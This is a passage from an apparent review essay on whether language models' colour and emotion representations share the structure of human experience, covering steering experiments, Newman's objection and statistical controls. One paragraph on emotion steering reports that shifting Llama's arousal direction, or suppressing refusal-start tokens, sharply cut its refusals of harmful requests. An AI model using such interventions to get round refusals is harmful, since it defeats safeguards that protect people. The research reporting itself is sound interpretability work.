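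*Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* likewise describes dependence as a matter of degree. People can't experience a colour's saturation apart from its brightness, whereas background music doesn't seem to change how an object looks. In intermediate cases, a colour's saturation can affect how large an object appears, and sounds can create the illusion of extra flashes. These effects show that one experience can alter another, as a loud noise can change how a wine tastes, but not that either experience is what it is because of its relation to the other.

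Relations that are the same for every colour can't help to distinguish one colour from another. If a flute sounds equally unlike red, green and blue, comparing each colour with the flute doesn't help to tell them apart. Warmth is more likely to help, because people associate it with red and yellow more than with blue and green. Thompson counts such associations among the facts about how colours look. In the thought experiment, Fred reports that one of his new hues is warm and seems to advance, while the other is cool and recedes. He also describes their emotional associations and their links to other senses.

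Emotional associations seem less essential, because they can change while a colour appears to stay the same. A patient may come to dread the green of a hospital corridor, but it would be surprising if the paint then looked less like turquoise. *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* distinguishes the "narrow" quality of one aspect of an experience, such as a colour, from the "broad" quality of a larger experience. The patient's dread plausibly belongs to the broad quality of being in the corridor, not the narrow quality of green. A strict holist would reject this division, and so would have to say that every change of mood changes every colour.

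Space is more plausibly part of colour. Thompson points out that we always see colours as features of some extended area, however small, and argues that this spatial setting is part of colour experience itself. If so, a complete match would have to include how colours relate to shapes and places as well as to each other.

Holism doesn't imply that everything beyond a model's colour ring counts against it. Writers often connect red with heat and blue with cold, so a model that learns from text might reproduce some of the relations humans find between colours and other qualities. A holist would have to compare those relations in the model and in humans before deciding how much of our red the model shared.

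## The view that the system has to use the structure

Paßler and Doerig think it is a mistake to compare two structures without asking whether either system does anything with them. Holists and people who think a matching part is enough disagree about which relations count, but both can leave this question out. Paßler and Doerig borrow the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of an ant whose trail happens to look like Winston Churchill. Churchill's face had no influence on the trail, and changing the trail would do nothing to Churchill. A ring of colours in a brain or a model might be a similar accident. This worry is related to the mathematician Max Newman's objection that claims about structure alone are almost trivially true.

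Philosophers such as William Ramsey and Nicholas Shea deal with this problem by asking whether a system can use the match. A structure is exploitable if differences in its relations would systematically affect later processing, and it is exploited if later processing actually depends on those relations. A road map is exploitable by anyone who can read it, but a driver who leaves it in the glove box isn't exploiting it. On this view, a colour ring inside a model counts only if later processing is sensitive to the distances between the colours.

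### The argument from reports

Paßler and Doerig's argument has three premises:

1. Neural structures mirror the structure of experience.
2. Under normal conditions, people's similarity ratings are systematically related to the structure of their experience.
3. The first premise can account for the second only if the neural structures that mirror experience also shape behaviour in a way that preserves structure.

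They conclude that if structuralism is to be testable, the neural structures that mirror experience must influence behaviour in this way.

The third premise is the easiest to doubt. An early visual area might feed two later ones, one that mirrors experience and another that produces the ratings. The ratings would then match experience even though the mirroring area had no influence on them. Paßler and Doerig can reply that ratings would be a poor guide to experience in such a brain, because a change to the mirroring area could alter how colours looked without altering any report. This gives researchers a good reason to look for structures that affect behaviour, but it doesn't rule out that a structure with no such effect could be the basis of an experience.

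### Four criteria

Paßler and Doerig propose four criteria for deciding which neural structures could underlie the contents of experience.

**Sensitivity** requires that changes in the structure affect later processing. Neurons in the visual cortex form a rough map of the visual field, but their physical layout fails this requirement because moving a neuron with all its connections intact would change nothing downstream. The order of the numbers in a model's activation vector also fails, since an engineer could reorder the numbers and rearrange the weights to match without changing any output.

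**Organization** requires the effect to be systematic, so that similar states have similar effects. Paul Revere's lantern code, "one if by land, two if by sea", was arbitrary, but if the brightness of a lantern had stood for the size of the army, similar signals would have meant similar things. Paßler and Doerig use this criterion against integrated information theory, which ties experience to the brain's whole pattern of possible causes and effects. Cutting a silent connection changes that pattern without necessarily changing what a person currently does or reports.

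**Exploitation** requires later processing to use the relations between representations. The number of waggles in a honeybee's dance corresponds to the distance of a food source, but bees respond to each dance separately and don't compare dances to work out how far apart two sources are. In a brain, a "winner-takes-all" stage could discard the relations between colours by passing on only the strongest signal. Red would then be as different from orange as from blue, even if the previous area had arranged the colours by similarity. Other researchers have proposed such a stage in colour processing, so even the ring in V4 might not meet this requirement.

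Contextualization requires researchers to consider what a structure is connected to. One two-dimensional space might have red–green and blue–yellow axes, while another with the same geometry has axes running from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to excited. Paßler and Doerig suggest that the two could swap roles if someone rewired their inputs and outputs.

This last point is pressing for language models because they arrange months and emotions, as well as colours, in circles. An evenly spaced ring of twelve hues would embed perfectly in an evenly spaced ring of twelve months. The hue ring is a colour ring because it is connected to colour words and colour questions, and its internal distances don't record that connection.

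This is why Paßler and Doerig reject two other views. Purely local structuralism locates a quality space in the connections within a sensory area. "Rich global" structuralism holds that the brain copies the sensory pattern into a widely shared workspace. Copying reproduces the pattern's geometry, but not the connections that make one axis red–green and another pleasant–unpleasant.

### Distance as later processing measures it

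A requirement of use could settle which of a model's dimensions belong in the comparison. Suppose that $J$ is a matrix recording how strongly a later output responds to small changes in each dimension of an activation. A small change $\delta$ then has an effective size of

$$\lVert J\delta\rVert.$$

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, use the term "pullback" for a geometry that measures the distance between activations by the distance between the outputs they produce. In this geometry, moving in a direction that doesn't affect the output counts as zero distance, however much of the activations' variance lies along that direction.

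The four hues in the earlier example had third coordinates of 0, 3, 0 and 3. If later processing depends only on the first two coordinates, the hues effectively form a perfect ring. If it depends equally on all three, red is closer to green than to yellow. If it depends only on the third, red and green are the same. The model's later processing then determines the projection, rather than the researcher. But a model that names colours with one set of directions and compares them with another would have two colour structures, so the right projection may depend on the task.

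### Months and weekdays

Researchers test for use by changing an activation and letting the rest of the model run. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) sets out two standard interventions on a direction $d$ of length 1. Steering adds a multiple of $d$ to the activation $h$. Ablation removes whatever $h$ has along $d$, relative to the average activation $\mu$:

$$h'=h-\big((h-\mu)^{\top}d\big)\,d.$$

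Steering tests whether a change along $d$ is enough to alter the output, and ablation tests whether the model needs that information. Any large change may disturb a model, so researchers repeat both tests with changes of equal size in random directions. A colour ring calls for a more demanding test. Moving the representation of orange slightly towards red should make the model judge orange more similar to red, by about as much as the geometry predicts.

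The ring of months shows why such tests are necessary. When Llama-3.1-8B is asked which month comes six months after August, the ring is present at the word "August", but the calculation doesn't use it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, instead of going halfway round the ring. When they copied the relevant part of its activation into an ordinary addition problem, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60 per cent of cases, and never a month.

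Wurgaft and colleagues found a ring that does affect the same model's answers. They fitted a curve through the model's activations for the seven days at layer 28 of 32. As they moved an activation along the curve, the most probable answer passed through the days in order, whereas a straight-line path often skipped some. Distances along the curve correlated with distances between the model's output probabilities, at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. The two studies are compatible, because a ring close to the output can shape an answer that the model calculated without a ring.

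Little processing remains after layer 28. When Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) intervened at layer 2 instead, in *Spokes, not a Ring*, the output changed in steps rather than smoothly, barely changing near each day and changing quickly in between. They also had the model complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the representation of Wednesday halfway to a neighbouring day shifted the predicted time by about a minute at most, but an equally large push in a direction outside the ring shifted it by one to two hours. The model seems to use seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. Weekdays are discrete, so colour, which Gupta and colleagues leave to future work, might behave differently.

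Models can use graded information. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) edited the vectors that encoded how strongly a verb favours one sentence structure over another, and the models' preferences shifted to match. The same vectors also encoded an error signal that had no effect on the models' output, so a vector can contain both information that a model uses and information that it doesn't.

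### Colour

The best evidence on colour comes from models that process images as well as text. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) found a direction for each of six colours by averaging activations for simple coloured shapes. When the models processed photographs, they removed each activation's component along the original colour's direction and added an equal amount along another colour's. In one example, Qwen described a red rose as blue. Across 300 such swaps, the three models tested reported the new colour 85 to 96 per cent of the time.

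Savietto and colleagues also tried directions from classifiers they had trained to detect colours. These worked in only 3.7 per cent of swaps in Qwen and Gemma, but in 61 per cent in the third model. A model may therefore hardly use a direction that helps a classifier to recognise a colour.

Swapping red for blue doesn't show that a model uses the distances between colours, because the swap would work equally well with a code as arbitrary as Revere's. Another of their experiments comes closer to showing this. They extracted vectors for 100 hues, which formed a warped ring with the greens bunched together, and asked the models which of several coloured squares was most similar to a target. How strongly a model favoured its answer correlated at 0.78 to 0.84 with similarity between the vectors, but only at 0.60 to 0.66 with distance on a standard colour wheel.

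This task requires the model to compare colours, unlike the bees, which don't compare dances. But the warped ring predicted the model's choice of square no better than the colour wheel did. The evidence is also correlational, because Savietto and colleagues didn't move a colour along the ring to see whether the model's choices changed to match.

Colour is harder to change in some models. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested the image-and-caption model CLIP on pictures of colour words in coloured ink. Changing the word in CLIP's representation succeeded for every pair of colours, but changing the ink colour succeeded for only 37 per cent of pairs and had almost no effect on average. Yet CLIP matched human colour similarity most closely in Wickramanayaka and Oizumi's comparison. A model's structure may therefore match human structure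 well without having much influence on the model's output.

### Emotion

Sun and colleagues provide the most detailed steering results for a human-like quality space. They steered Llama 3.1-8B along its valence and arousal directions while it answered 130 emotionally neutral prompts, then used an automatic scorer to rate the text from 1 to 5. Steering towards pleasantness raised the valence score by up to 0.75, and steering the other way lowered it by up to 0.73. Steering towards higher arousal raised the arousal score by 0.50, and steering towards lower arousal reduced it by 0.16, with little effect on valence.

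Changing valence in either direction also raised arousal. Similarly, people tend to rate very pleasant and very unpleasant language as more arousing than neutral language.

Steering along the arousal direction also changed how often the model refused harmful requests. It refused 86.5 per cent of them without steering, 59.5 per cent after a moderate increase in arousal, and 93.5 per cent after an equal decrease. Random directions changed the refusal rate by no more than 2 or 3 percentage points. The strongest steering had larger effects but often produced abnormal text, so the moderate results are more informative.

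These experiments show that the two directions affect what the model writes, but the effect may be largely on its choice of words. Sun and colleagues identified 21 tokens, such as "can't" and "Here", that often begin refusals or helpful answers. When they stopped the model from updating its scores for these tokens, refusals fell from 86.5 to 26 per cent even without steering, while doing the same for 21 random tokens had no effect. They suggest that steering works by making such words more or less likely.

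The directions clearly pass Paßler and Doerig's sensitivity test and probably pass their organization test. They are less certain to pass the exploitation test, because changing the tone of a text doesn't require comparing emotions. It is also doubtful that they pass the context test if the "arousal" direction mainly makes some words more likely. Sun and colleagues say they make no claim about what the model experiences.

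### Structure that fades

The colour ring that Singh and Chopra found is clearest in the early-middle layers and then weakens. Structure can fade because a model has used it, so the weakening does not show that the ring goes unused. In the months task, for example, Feucht and colleagues could replace the starting month with near-perfect success just before one processing step in layer 18. Just after that step, success fell by about 80 points, and the answer began to appear in place of the starting month.

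The ring's fading is equally compatible with the model never using it. Word statistics can produce a ring whether or not a model uses it, and later layers may overwrite it as they predict the next word. Singh and Chopra describe their analysis as primarily descriptive, so it can't distinguish these explanations. Their prompts would suit a direct test, because the models complete them with phrases such as "dark red" and "maroon". A researcher could remove the plane containing the ring at the layer where the ring is clearest, then check whether these descriptions get worse and whether the errors tend to be neighbouring hues. Removing a random plane would be the control.

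Emotion structure lasts into later layers, but that alone also doesn't show that the model uses it. Sun and colleagues steered every layer at once, so we can't tell from their results which layers matter.

### Colour metaphors

Before many of these experiments, researchers tested models' grasp of colour only through their answers. *Blood Is Red, Math Is Blue* (Savchuk, 2025) describes a study in which more than 500 men with typical colour vision, more than 150 colour-blind men and GPT-3.5 matched words with one of a dozen colours. Many of the words had no standard colour, including "math" and the invented word "gricker". Within each human group, about 20 to 40 per cent of people chose the same colour for a given word, compared with the 8 per cent expected by chance.

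The two groups of men agreed with each other more than with GPT-3.5. All three linked maths with blue, but for "gricker" people most often chose grey, while GPT-3.5 overwhelmingly chose green. GPT-3.5 did worst when it had to reverse an association. When asked for a colour for the opposite of maths, people most often chose pink and GPT-3.5 chose purple. According to a release from USC Chan, a division of the University of Southern California, the model also often failed on new metaphors such as "the meeting made him burgundy".

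The researchers took these results as evidence that seeing colours helps people understand them. The results are weaker evidence about whether GPT-3.5 used a colour ring. Blue's opposite on the ring is yellow or orange, so people didn't use the ring to answer the question about maths either. The study mainly tested links between colours and other things, which matter more to a holist than to someone who compares colours only with each other.

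GPT-3.5 is also several generations old. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* reports that GPT-4's ratings of how well colours fit concepts correlate strongly with people's. That study treats GPT-4 as a system that learned from images as well as text, so GPT-4's success doesn't show that text is enough. We also can't tell from a model's answers alone which internal structure produced them.

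### Which theories of consciousness allow a quality space

Paßler and Doerig present their criteria as a challenge to Fleming and Shea, who ask which theories of consciousness can accommodate a quality space. Fleming and Shea distinguish two versions of the idea. In the modest version, people experience only the relations between things they are currently experiencing, such as a red cup beside an orange one. In the "whole-structure" version, the entire space of possible colours affects how each colour looks, even when it appears alone.

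All the theories they consider can accommodate the modest version, but they differ on the other.

| Theory | What makes a sensory state conscious | Can the whole quality space affect each experience? |
|---|---|---|
| Localist | Activity within sensory areas | Yes |
| Full-content workspace or higher-order | Another state repeats or represents its content in full | Only if that state carries the whole structure too |
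| Perceptual reality monitoring | A monitoring process classes the signal as real | Possibly, but with difficulty |
| Lean workspace or higher-order | The brain shares or tags the state without copying its content | Yes |

Fleming and Shea propose an experiment to distinguish the two versions. A researcher would disable part of an animal's colour space, then artificially recreate exactly the activity that red used to produce. Red should look different if the whole structure matters, and the same if only current relations matter. Paßler and Doerig would presumably also want to know whether the later processing that uses this activity had changed.

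The theories also disagree about whether use is enough. According to full-content theories, similarities in sensory areas can influence behaviour, but they contribute to experience only if the further state reproduces them. A colour ring in a language model could therefore pass every steering test and still not meet this requirement.

### Reading out and feeling

Critics can object that using a structure is not the same as experiencing it. A printer uses distances between colours when it replaces a shade it can't print with the nearest one it can, and few people think it sees colours. Paßler and Doerig can accept this objection, because their criteria are for choosing among structures in people, who are already known to be conscious.

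Their argument also relies on the premise that people's reports normally follow their experiences. Nobody has established anything similar for language models. A machine's use of a structure therefore supports at most the claim that, if the model had colour experiences, a ring that guides its colour judgments would be a better candidate for the structure of those experiences than one that has no effect.

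Another objection is that "use" excludes very little. If a researcher can decode something from a subspace, an engineer could probably add a layer that uses it, which would make almost any subspace exploitable. Requiring the system to actually exploit the structure excludes more, as the failed classifier directions and the idle error signal show. Ablation during ordinary tasks is better evidence of actual exploitation than steering, because steering can push a model into states it never normally enters, where its response shows only what it could do with the structure.

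The contextualization criterion raises a harder problem for comparisons with machines. In people, the colour ring receives signals from the eyes, and it guides reaching for ripe fruit as well as talking about it. In a text-only model, both the inputs and the outputs are words. If all of that context helps to determine what the ring represents, the model's ring doesn't have the same content as ours, even if it guides similarity judgments perfectly, but it might if only the connection to those judgments counts. Paßler and Doerig don't specify how much of the context has to match, so the question of whether a partial match is enough applies to a structure's connections as well as its dimensions.

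## The objection that a match is easy to find and proves little

Even after a researcher settles how much of a structure must match and whether the system must use it, a critic can object that matches are easy to find and prove little. The objection is partly philosophical, since given enough items, some relation among them always has the form of the colour ring. There is also a statistical problem, because a layer with 4,096 dimensions has so many directions that a search can find almost any shape.

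### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that science reveals only the structure of the external world. Newman replied in 1928 that we would then know almost nothing about the world except how many things it contains, because any large enough collection of things can have any given structure.

In every model with enough states, whatever it has learned, some relation gives some of the states the structure of human colour. To prove this, we can pair four of a model's states, say those for a comma, a verb, Paris and the number 7, with red, yellow, green and blue, and call two states "adjacent" whenever their hues are neighbours on the colour ring. The four states then form a ring, and the pairing is an isomorphism. We can match distances too, by defining the distance between two states as the distance between their hues.

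In *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, Kleiner (2024) applies the objection to experience. The claim that experience has a certain structure usually means that its items are qualities of experience and that the relation between them exists. But Newman's construction always supplies such a relation, so the claim establishes only how many qualities there are.

Kleiner thinks the problem is worst for non-human systems. With people, a researcher can point to two patches and explain that the relation is how alike they look. Animals can't follow such an explanation, and Kleiner argues that language models don't use words as we do. A theory about either would have to describe the structure abstractly, as integrated information theory already does. That theory computes a mathematical structure for any system but doesn't translate it into colours or sounds.

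Chalmers (2012), in *Phenomenal Structuralism*, finds a similar problem with numerical dimensions. In a simplified model of vision, each point in the visual field has three numbers between −1 and 1, for its position on red–green, yellow–blue and brightness axes. If any way of assigning numbers to experiences counts as a dimension, any collection of experiences no larger than the set of real numbers will fit this description. Likewise, if any function of a model's activations could count as hue, any set of its vectors would form a colour ring.

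### Structural and structuralist claims

Newman's objection is a more serious problem for some claims than for others. Kleiner distinguishes structural approaches, which use mathematics to describe experience, from structuralist ones, on which relations alone fix each experience. A structural approach is compatible with qualities that have a character of their own. It also lets researchers specify which relation they mean, as Singh and Chopra did when they compared human similarity data with cosine distances between activation vectors. Their comparison could have found no match. A structuralist who may mention only the form of a relation can't answer the objection this way.

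Chalmers describes a dilemma for structuralists. If they call the dimensions of colour experience "redness" and "blueness", their description is informative but no longer purely structural. If they call them only "dimensions of colour", the coordinates (1, 0, 1) could stand for pure red or pure blue, depending on which axis comes first.

Asymmetries in colour space might settle which is which, but Chalmers doubts that any amount of structure is enough. Frank Jackson, who invented Fred, also imagined Mary, a scientist confined to a black-and-white room. Mary could learn every structural fact about the experience of seeing a rose and still not know what seeing one is like. A structuralist can deny that she is missing anything. Chalmers thinks she is, but he has some sympathy for the idea that the science of consciousness should concentrate on structure.

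Kleiner also argues that structure-preserving maps don't explain experience. Such a map presupposes a structure on each side. If only one side had a structure, anyone could define the other to fit, as in the example of the comma and the verb. The map also links points on one side to points on the other without determining which structure there is, so it doesn't show how the structure would have differed under other conditions, which most accounts of scientific explanation require. Kleiner compares the brain to a computer game, whose code determines how a scene looks although nothing in the code resembles the scene.

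This argument doesn't undermine comparisons between people and machines, which test whether two structures match, not why they match. Researchers also measure the two structures separately, so neither is defined to fit the other. But if Kleiner is right, a colour ring in a model could not explain why the model had colour experiences, even if it did have them. The same objection applies to Fink's claim that a structural mapping can explain the character of an experience.

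### Natural relations and causes

A common reply to Newman is that only natural relations count. The philosopher David Lewis introduced this idea, and Chalmers suggests that dimensions of experience may have to correspond to its natural or fundamental aspects. The relation that made a comma "adjacent" to a verb is not natural.

Kleiner reviews several problems with this reply. Scientists' views about which relations are natural may change, and separating natural relations from invented ones may require non-structural language. The reply also depends on experience having mathematical relations already in it, but nobody experiences colours as a metric space.

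Kleiner prefers the condition described earlier, that a structure belongs to experience only if some aspect of experience changes exactly when the structure breaks. Weaker conditions fail. If we require only that each mathematical relation be paired with some felt relation, nothing connects the two. Requiring both to link the same number of items helps little, because very different relations can link two items. Requiring that the same changes preserve both does connect them, and an invented relation may not meet this requirement.

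Kleiner proves that no single relation that distinguishes every quality from every other can meet this condition. The matching aspect of experience would have to vanish whenever any quality changed places with another. Yet it would also have to occur in more than one experience, and a change between two of these would preserve it. Structuralism requires relations to distinguish every quality, so a structuralist who accepts this condition needs several relations that do so only in combination.

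Nobody can check whether a machine meets a condition about aspects of experience. But Kleiner also gives a general version, which applies to any properties that researchers can observe as conditions vary. Under that version, a relation between a model's colour states would count if something else about the model changed exactly when the relation broke. The model's judgments of colour similarity are an obvious candidate, and using them would bring this condition close to the view that a system has to use the structure.

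Treating distances between activations as natural relations also needs defending. In a simple network, an engineer could multiply every activation vector by an invertible matrix and build the inverse into the next layer's weights. The outputs would stay the same, but the distances could change greatly. LLaMA-3-8B allows fewer such changes because it rescales each vector to a standard length before using it. The engineer could still rotate, reflect or uniformly enlarge the whole space, but these changes preserve the angles between vectors. Cosine distance depends only on those angles, so it is less arbitrary for such a model than it might seem.

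A stricter reply to Newman is to require that the relations have effects. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate the need for this requirement with Othello-GPT, a model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Classifiers could predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. But a classifier might recover only the list of moves from the activations, then compute the board using rules it learned in its own training. Interventions like the steering and ablation described earlier can rule out this possibility.

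Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that even causal tests can become trivial. They studied a test of whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. A researcher translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, replaces one variable with its value for a different input, and translates back. The network passes if its output is the one the algorithm would give after the same replacement. Sutter and colleagues prove that if any reversible translation is allowed, every network that solves a task can be matched perfectly with any algorithm for it. The proof also assumes, among other things, that each layer keeps all the information about the input.

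In practice, the problem extends beyond what the proof covers. Sutter and colleagues tested small language models on sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". With a flexible translation, the algorithm fitted perfectly even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task. Only a fully trained model gave a near-perfect fit with linear translations.

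Sutter and colleagues scored these fits on new examples, so testing on new data is not enough if the translation is powerful enough to create the match itself. Simple interventions are safer. Savietto and colleagues, for example, swapped one colour for another in vision-language models using directions found by averaging activations, a method much less able to create the effect itself.

### Fitting any ring to 50 colours

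Linear maps are much less flexible, but they can still fit any arrangement of a small number of items. Suppose a researcher has activation vectors for 50 colours, each with 4,096 numbers, and wants to send them to 50 points on a ring. Let the rows of a matrix $X$ be the vectors and the rows of $Y$ be the target points. The researcher needs a matrix $W$, with 4,096 rows and two columns, such that $XW=Y$. If the vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, then $XX^{\top}$ has an inverse, and the solution is

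$$W=X^{\top}(XX^{\top})^{-1}Y,\qquad\text{since}\qquad XW=XX^{\top}(XX^{\top})^{-1}Y=Y.$$

This derivation doesn't depend on what $Y$ contains. The fit is just as exact if the researcher shuffles the labels, so that red lands between green and blue, or replaces the ring with a map of 50 cities. Each target coordinate imposes only 50 equations on 4,096 weights, and 50 vectors in so many dimensions are almost always linearly independent, so the equations almost always have an exact solution.

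In an example with four hues, the researcher's choice of plane determines which ring appears. If each hue has its own dimension, red is (1, 0, 0, 0), yellow is (0, 1, 0, 0), green is (0, 0, 1, 0) and blue is (0, 0, 0, 1). All four are equally far apart, so the full space contains no ring. Plotting the first number minus the third against the second minus the fourth puts red opposite green and yellow opposite blue, as on the human ring. Plotting the first minus the second against the third minus the fourth puts red opposite yellow and green opposite blue.

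The problem remains even if only orthogonal projections are allowed. With 50 colours, 4,046 independent directions are perpendicular to all the colours' vectors, so adding them to the columns of $W$ doesn't move any projected point. A researcher can therefore add them to make the two columns equal in length and perpendicular to each other. This means that for any chosen ring, the space contains a plane in which the projected colours form that ring exactly, apart from its size.

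However, each of these rings would hold only about 4 per cent of the variance if the 50 vectors were equally long and all at right angles to one another. A ring that holds much more is less likely to result from the researcher's choice of plane.

The best test is whether a linear map can place colours that the researcher left out when fitting it. If the vectors reflect colour, the new colours should land near their true positions, whereas a map fitted to shuffled labels places them no better than chance. Sun and colleagues' test on new words meets this standard, unlike their fit to the original 27 emotions. The test is much harder when the researcher leaves out every blue than when they leave out one orange, which the map can place fairly well by interpolating between a red and a yellow.

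### Scores that arise by chance

Even a comparison that fits nothing can score above zero by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, calculate how much for two kinds of measure. Suppose that two unrelated systems represent the same $n$ items in $d_x$ and $d_y$ dimensions, and that all the dimensions are independent with a variance of 1. Their cross-covariance matrix $\widetilde{C}$ records how each dimension of one system varies with each dimension of the other. Every true value is zero, but in a sample of $n$ items, each squared entry averages $1/(n-1)$. There are $d_xd_y$ entries, so the expected total is

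$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\widetilde{C}\rVert^2=\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}.$$

Wider models therefore start with more apparent agreement. This affects centred kernel alignment (CKA), the measure Loyola and colleagues used. CKA adjusts for how much each system varies on its own, but the chance score still rises with the number of dimensions relative to the number of items. For example, with 122 colours, random vectors with 4,096 equally active dimensions would score about 0.15 against an unrelated three-dimensional colour space.

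Real activations vary mainly along far fewer directions, so their chance score should be lower. Loyola and colleagues ran checks and argue that these show the rise and fall of alignment across layers is not an artefact of the measure. That makes the pattern more credible, but a small raw score is still hard to interpret without its chance baseline.

A different measure is the share of each item's $k$ nearest neighbours that are the same in both systems. For unrelated systems, the expected share is $k/(n-1)$, because each of the other $n-1$ items has that chance of being in a random set of $k$. This baseline doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, but it rises as the number of items falls. Gröger and colleagues used 10 neighbours and 1,024 items, which gives a baseline of about 1 per cent. With 10 neighbours and 50 colours, it would be about 20 per cent.

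The average RSA score over all possible shuffles of the items is exactly zero, however many dimensions the model has. But individual scores can be far from zero when there are few items, and choosing the best-scoring layer favours high chance scores. If 32 layers had independent, normally distributed chance scores, the highest would be about two standard deviations above the average. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the increase is usually smaller in practice, but it still tends to grow with the number of layers.

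Abdou and colleagues' results show how misleading the best layer can be. When they gave BERT colour words without a sentence, its best layer had a correlation of 0.16 with CIELAB, but the average over all layers was only 0.01. In simple sentences about coloured objects, the best layer had a correlation of 0.24 and the average was 0.19, so the choice of layer mattered much less.

### Measuring the baseline by shuffling

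Gröger and colleagues also describe a way to measure the chance baseline directly. To compare human colour ratings with the best layer of a model, a researcher could use it as follows:

1. Score every layer against the human ratings and keep the highest score, $s_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Shuffle the colours on the human side, so that the ratings for red might go with the model's vector for green. Score every layer using this same shuffle, and again keep the highest score.
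3. Repeat the second step with 200 different shuffles.
4. Sort the 200 shuffled scores and the real one from lowest to highest, and take the 191st as the threshold $\tau$. If the two systems are unrelated, the real score has at most a 5 per cent chance of exceeding it.
5. Rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and the maximum possible score, $s_{\max}$, stays the same:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\,0\right).$$

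With a threshold of 0.25 and a maximum of 1, a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.20, while a raw score of 0.24 becomes 0.

Picking the best layer again after each shuffle is essential, because Gröger and colleagues found in simulations with random data that correcting each layer separately and then picking the best still inflated the result. They devised the method to test claims that different networks are converging. It removed much of the apparent agreement in overall layout but not in nearest neighbours.

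Passing this test shows only that the two systems are related in some way. A model that only separated light colours from dark ones could beat almost every shuffle without having a colour ring. The test also assumes that the items are interchangeable. If some colour descriptions contain a basic colour word and others don't, for example, a researcher may need to shuffle within each group.

### Controls and what they rule out

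Several other controls address particular explanations for a match.

| Control | What the researcher does | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled targets | Gives each colour the position or ratings of another | A score that any arrangement of colours would get |
| Untrained network | Replaces the learned weights with random ones | A match that comes from the inputs, the network's design or a flexible map |
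| Control task | Gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears | A classifier that does the learning itself |
| Rotated colour codes | Changes every code but keeps the relations between colours | Recall of memorised codes |
| Randomly reassigned codes | Breaks the relations between colours | Success that doesn't depend on those relations |

Untrained networks are a particularly useful control for studies that use colour codes. Similar colours often have codes that share characters, so even random weights might give those colours somewhat similar vectors. The same could happen with pitches written as numbers.

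A probe is a classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations. Its accuracy depends on what it learns in training as well as on what the activations contain. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks, in which a probe predicts a random label assigned to each word. The label has nothing to do with the word's meaning, so the probe has to learn it. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If selectivity is low, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers can't tell whether the probe has found relevant structure or exploited something else.

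Abdou and colleagues used a version of this control for their linear maps. They randomly shuffled the CIELAB positions of the colour chips, refitted the maps and averaged the results over ten shuffles. Selectivity was high for both simple and complex maps, so the maps' success on the real colours was not due to memorisation.

Control tasks can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that uses prompts to extract information from a model instead of training a separate classifier. When each word was assigned a random part of speech, the method still predicted it with 74 per cent accuracy, only 20 points less than for real parts of speech. By this measure, it would be the least selective method in the comparison, although the other tests suggested the opposite. The model itself may be able to learn random labels, so a high score on the control task doesn't always mean that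 the probe did all the learning.

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, designed their control to rule out memorisation. GPT-3 had probably seen many web pages that list colour names with their red, green and blue values, so it might name colours correctly without representing how they are related. They therefore rotated the whole space of 367 colours by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, which gave each name a new code but kept the distances between colours the same. In another version, they assigned the names to codes at random, which destroyed those relations.

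Each prompt gave GPT-3 six primary and secondary colours and 57 others from one region of the space. GPT-3 then had to name colours outside that region. The table shows how often the correct name was its first answer or among its first three.

| Colour codes | First answer | First three answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 34% |
| Rotated | 21% | 36% |
| Randomly assigned | 11% | 13% |

Rotation made almost no difference to accuracy, but random assignment cut it by half or more. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a look-up table of memorised codes could hardly produce this result. If the axis of rotation is one of the three colour axes, a 90-degree turn just swaps two of the numbers in each code and reverses one of them, so GPT-3 might have worked out this rule and used it with codes it had memorised. That seems a lot to expect of GPT-3, though, and it would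 still have to treat the colours as a system.

The effect was modest. The scoring was also generous, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red", which may be why GPT-3 got some answers right even with random codes. The smaller models gained little or nothing when the relations were kept intact. The experiment shows that GPT-3 could use relations between colours, but not that it had the human colour ring, because distances between screen codes differ from the similarities people perceive.

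### Findings that needed no fitted map

The problem of the 50 colours does not apply to some of the evidence, because nobody fitted a map from the model to human data. Singh and Chopra's RSA scores and two-dimensional maps come directly from the model's distances, and the distance comparisons by Abdou and colleagues also involved no fitting. Those comparisons covered only 18 colour words, but BERT's best layer still correlated significantly with CIELAB, and none of the correlations were significant after shuffling.

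These researchers still had to choose prompts, layers and a measure of distance, and these choices can affect the result. Singh and Chopra illustrate the match for colour with the map from the best layer, but they also report the scores for every layer. Several models show a similar peak, and that similarity is harder to attribute to a lucky choice. The linear maps, reweighted features and pruned models described earlier are more open to the sceptic's objection, so the case for them depends on the tests with new items.

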